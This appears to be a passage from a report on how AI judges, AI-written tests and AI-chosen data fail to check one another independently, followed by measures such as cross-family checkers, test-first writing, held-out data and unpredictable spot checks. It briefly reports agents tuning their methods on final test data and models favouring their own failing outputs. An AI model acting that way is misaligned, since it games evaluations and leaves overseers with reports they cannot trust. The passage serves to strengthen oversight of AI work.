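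Models can favor their own output even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models predict whether programs would pass particular tests, which the researchers could check by running the programs. Most of the models wrongly passed their own failing programs more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. The ratio is this large partly because GPT-5 judged 97% of all tests correctly, so it seldom passed other models' failures.

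Such results need not mean that models favour themselves. If GPT-5 had recognised the input on which its program fails, it would probably have written the program differently. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by examining how judges treat other models' answers to questions that the judges themselves get wrong. Only 51% of earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant, though these accounted for about 90% of the total effect. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that much of strong models' preference for their own answers is justified because the answers are better, and that the harmful part persists mainly on tasks that the judge does badly.

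Hiding which model wrote an answer could prevent favouritism, but it would not help a judge notice mistakes it would make itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges of medical answers ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and knowing which model had written an answer changed the effect by only about 8%. Excluding a model from judging itself is not enough either. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

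### Tests, sources and data with a common origin

An AI that tests its own program may copy the program's mistake into the test. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, give an example from a widely used Java library. A function was meant to check whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if they are stored as different types of object. A faulty version returned "false" for two copies of "abc" stored as different types. A model that read this code wrote a test requiring "false", so the faulty version passes the test and the corrected one fails.

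Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how writing tests before or after the code affects the number of faults they catch, using five models and programs known to be faulty. Tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them after the program, and 25% when it wrote them before any code. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

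Several sources can repeat a single mistake. If three reports each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a fact, and they err independently, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If two of them copied the third, the probability is still 10%. For example, the three mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew all relied on the same faulty argument, so together they were only one piece of evidence for it. AI-written web pages make such copying harder to trace, because a model may rephrase a claim without naming its source.

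Rerunning code repeats any errors in it, as with the script that added random noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85. Writing new code is a stronger check, but it may not be independent either. The agents that wrote the 48 missile-launch programs each started from scratch, and many still arrived at the same wrong circle.

Experiments lose independence if the AI chooses which data count. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and an AI tests it on 20 separate groups of patients and reports only the best result. At the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one group will show a "significant" effect, even if all the measurements are real. Some of the agents in *Into the Unknown* did something similar by developing their methods on data meant for the final test.

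### What makes checks more independent

Using a checker from a different model family helps, though less than the different name suggests. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models and compared how often answers were right overall with how often they were right when a model had approved them. The gain from approval was largest when the checker came from another family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

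The leading judges tested by Hossain and colleagues, however, were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as Gemini models were with each other (0.40). Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. It also raised the panel's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each more accurate alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the leading models were much less accurate and the mixed panel did best. Greater independence evidently makes up for only a limited loss of individual accuracy.

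Writing tests first keeps a program's mistakes out of its tests. If the program already exists, Zhao and colleagues recommend having a model describe what it is meant to do, then giving only this description to the model that writes the tests. In the Java example, the new test correctly required "true" and exposed the fault. But a model can misunderstand the task and carry the misunderstanding into both the tests and the program, so a person still has to confirm what the right output is. According to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), AI-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults in AI-written code, even when the model had a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults.

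Outside reference material can correct an AI grader's tendency to score too high. Without any, o3's scores for proofs were on average 0.92 points higher than experts' scores. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the average difference almost disappeared, and the typical error fell from 1.68 to 0.96 points. These results probably overstate the improvement, because the experts had used the same marking schemes and o3 did worse with alternative ones.

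*Withholding data* from the AI prevents it from fitting its work to the test. Ma and colleagues found that all three models' proofs scored lower on competition problems released after the models' training data ended. The newer problems could have been harder, but the drop is a reason to distrust scores on material the models may have seen. For an experiment, someone other than the AI can set aside the final test data before work begins.

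*Random spot checks* can find the errors that every checker shares. Often a person reviews only the outputs on which the checkers disagree, and so would never see the 29 items on which Kohli's judges were unanimously wrong. The sample has to include outputs that all the checkers accepted, and the AI must not be able to predict which ones. If 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. They also used 100 such examples to choose between a plain majority vote and more elaborate rules, and this selected the plain majority on all eight sets of factual claims they tested. The trusted examples were therefore more useful for measuring the judges than for improving the vote.

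Judging before seeing the AI's argument removes one shared influence, and it made Zhou's AI judge far less likely to accept wrong answers. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people were better at judging the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong when they didn't see its explanations. But the explanations improved their accuracy overall.

Reaching a verdict before reading the AI's explanation gives a checker little protection by itself. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, the AI's wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs even though they had already rated each headline themselves. The first verdict is an independent check only if it stays on record, so that someone can compare it with the AI's answer before the checker revises it.
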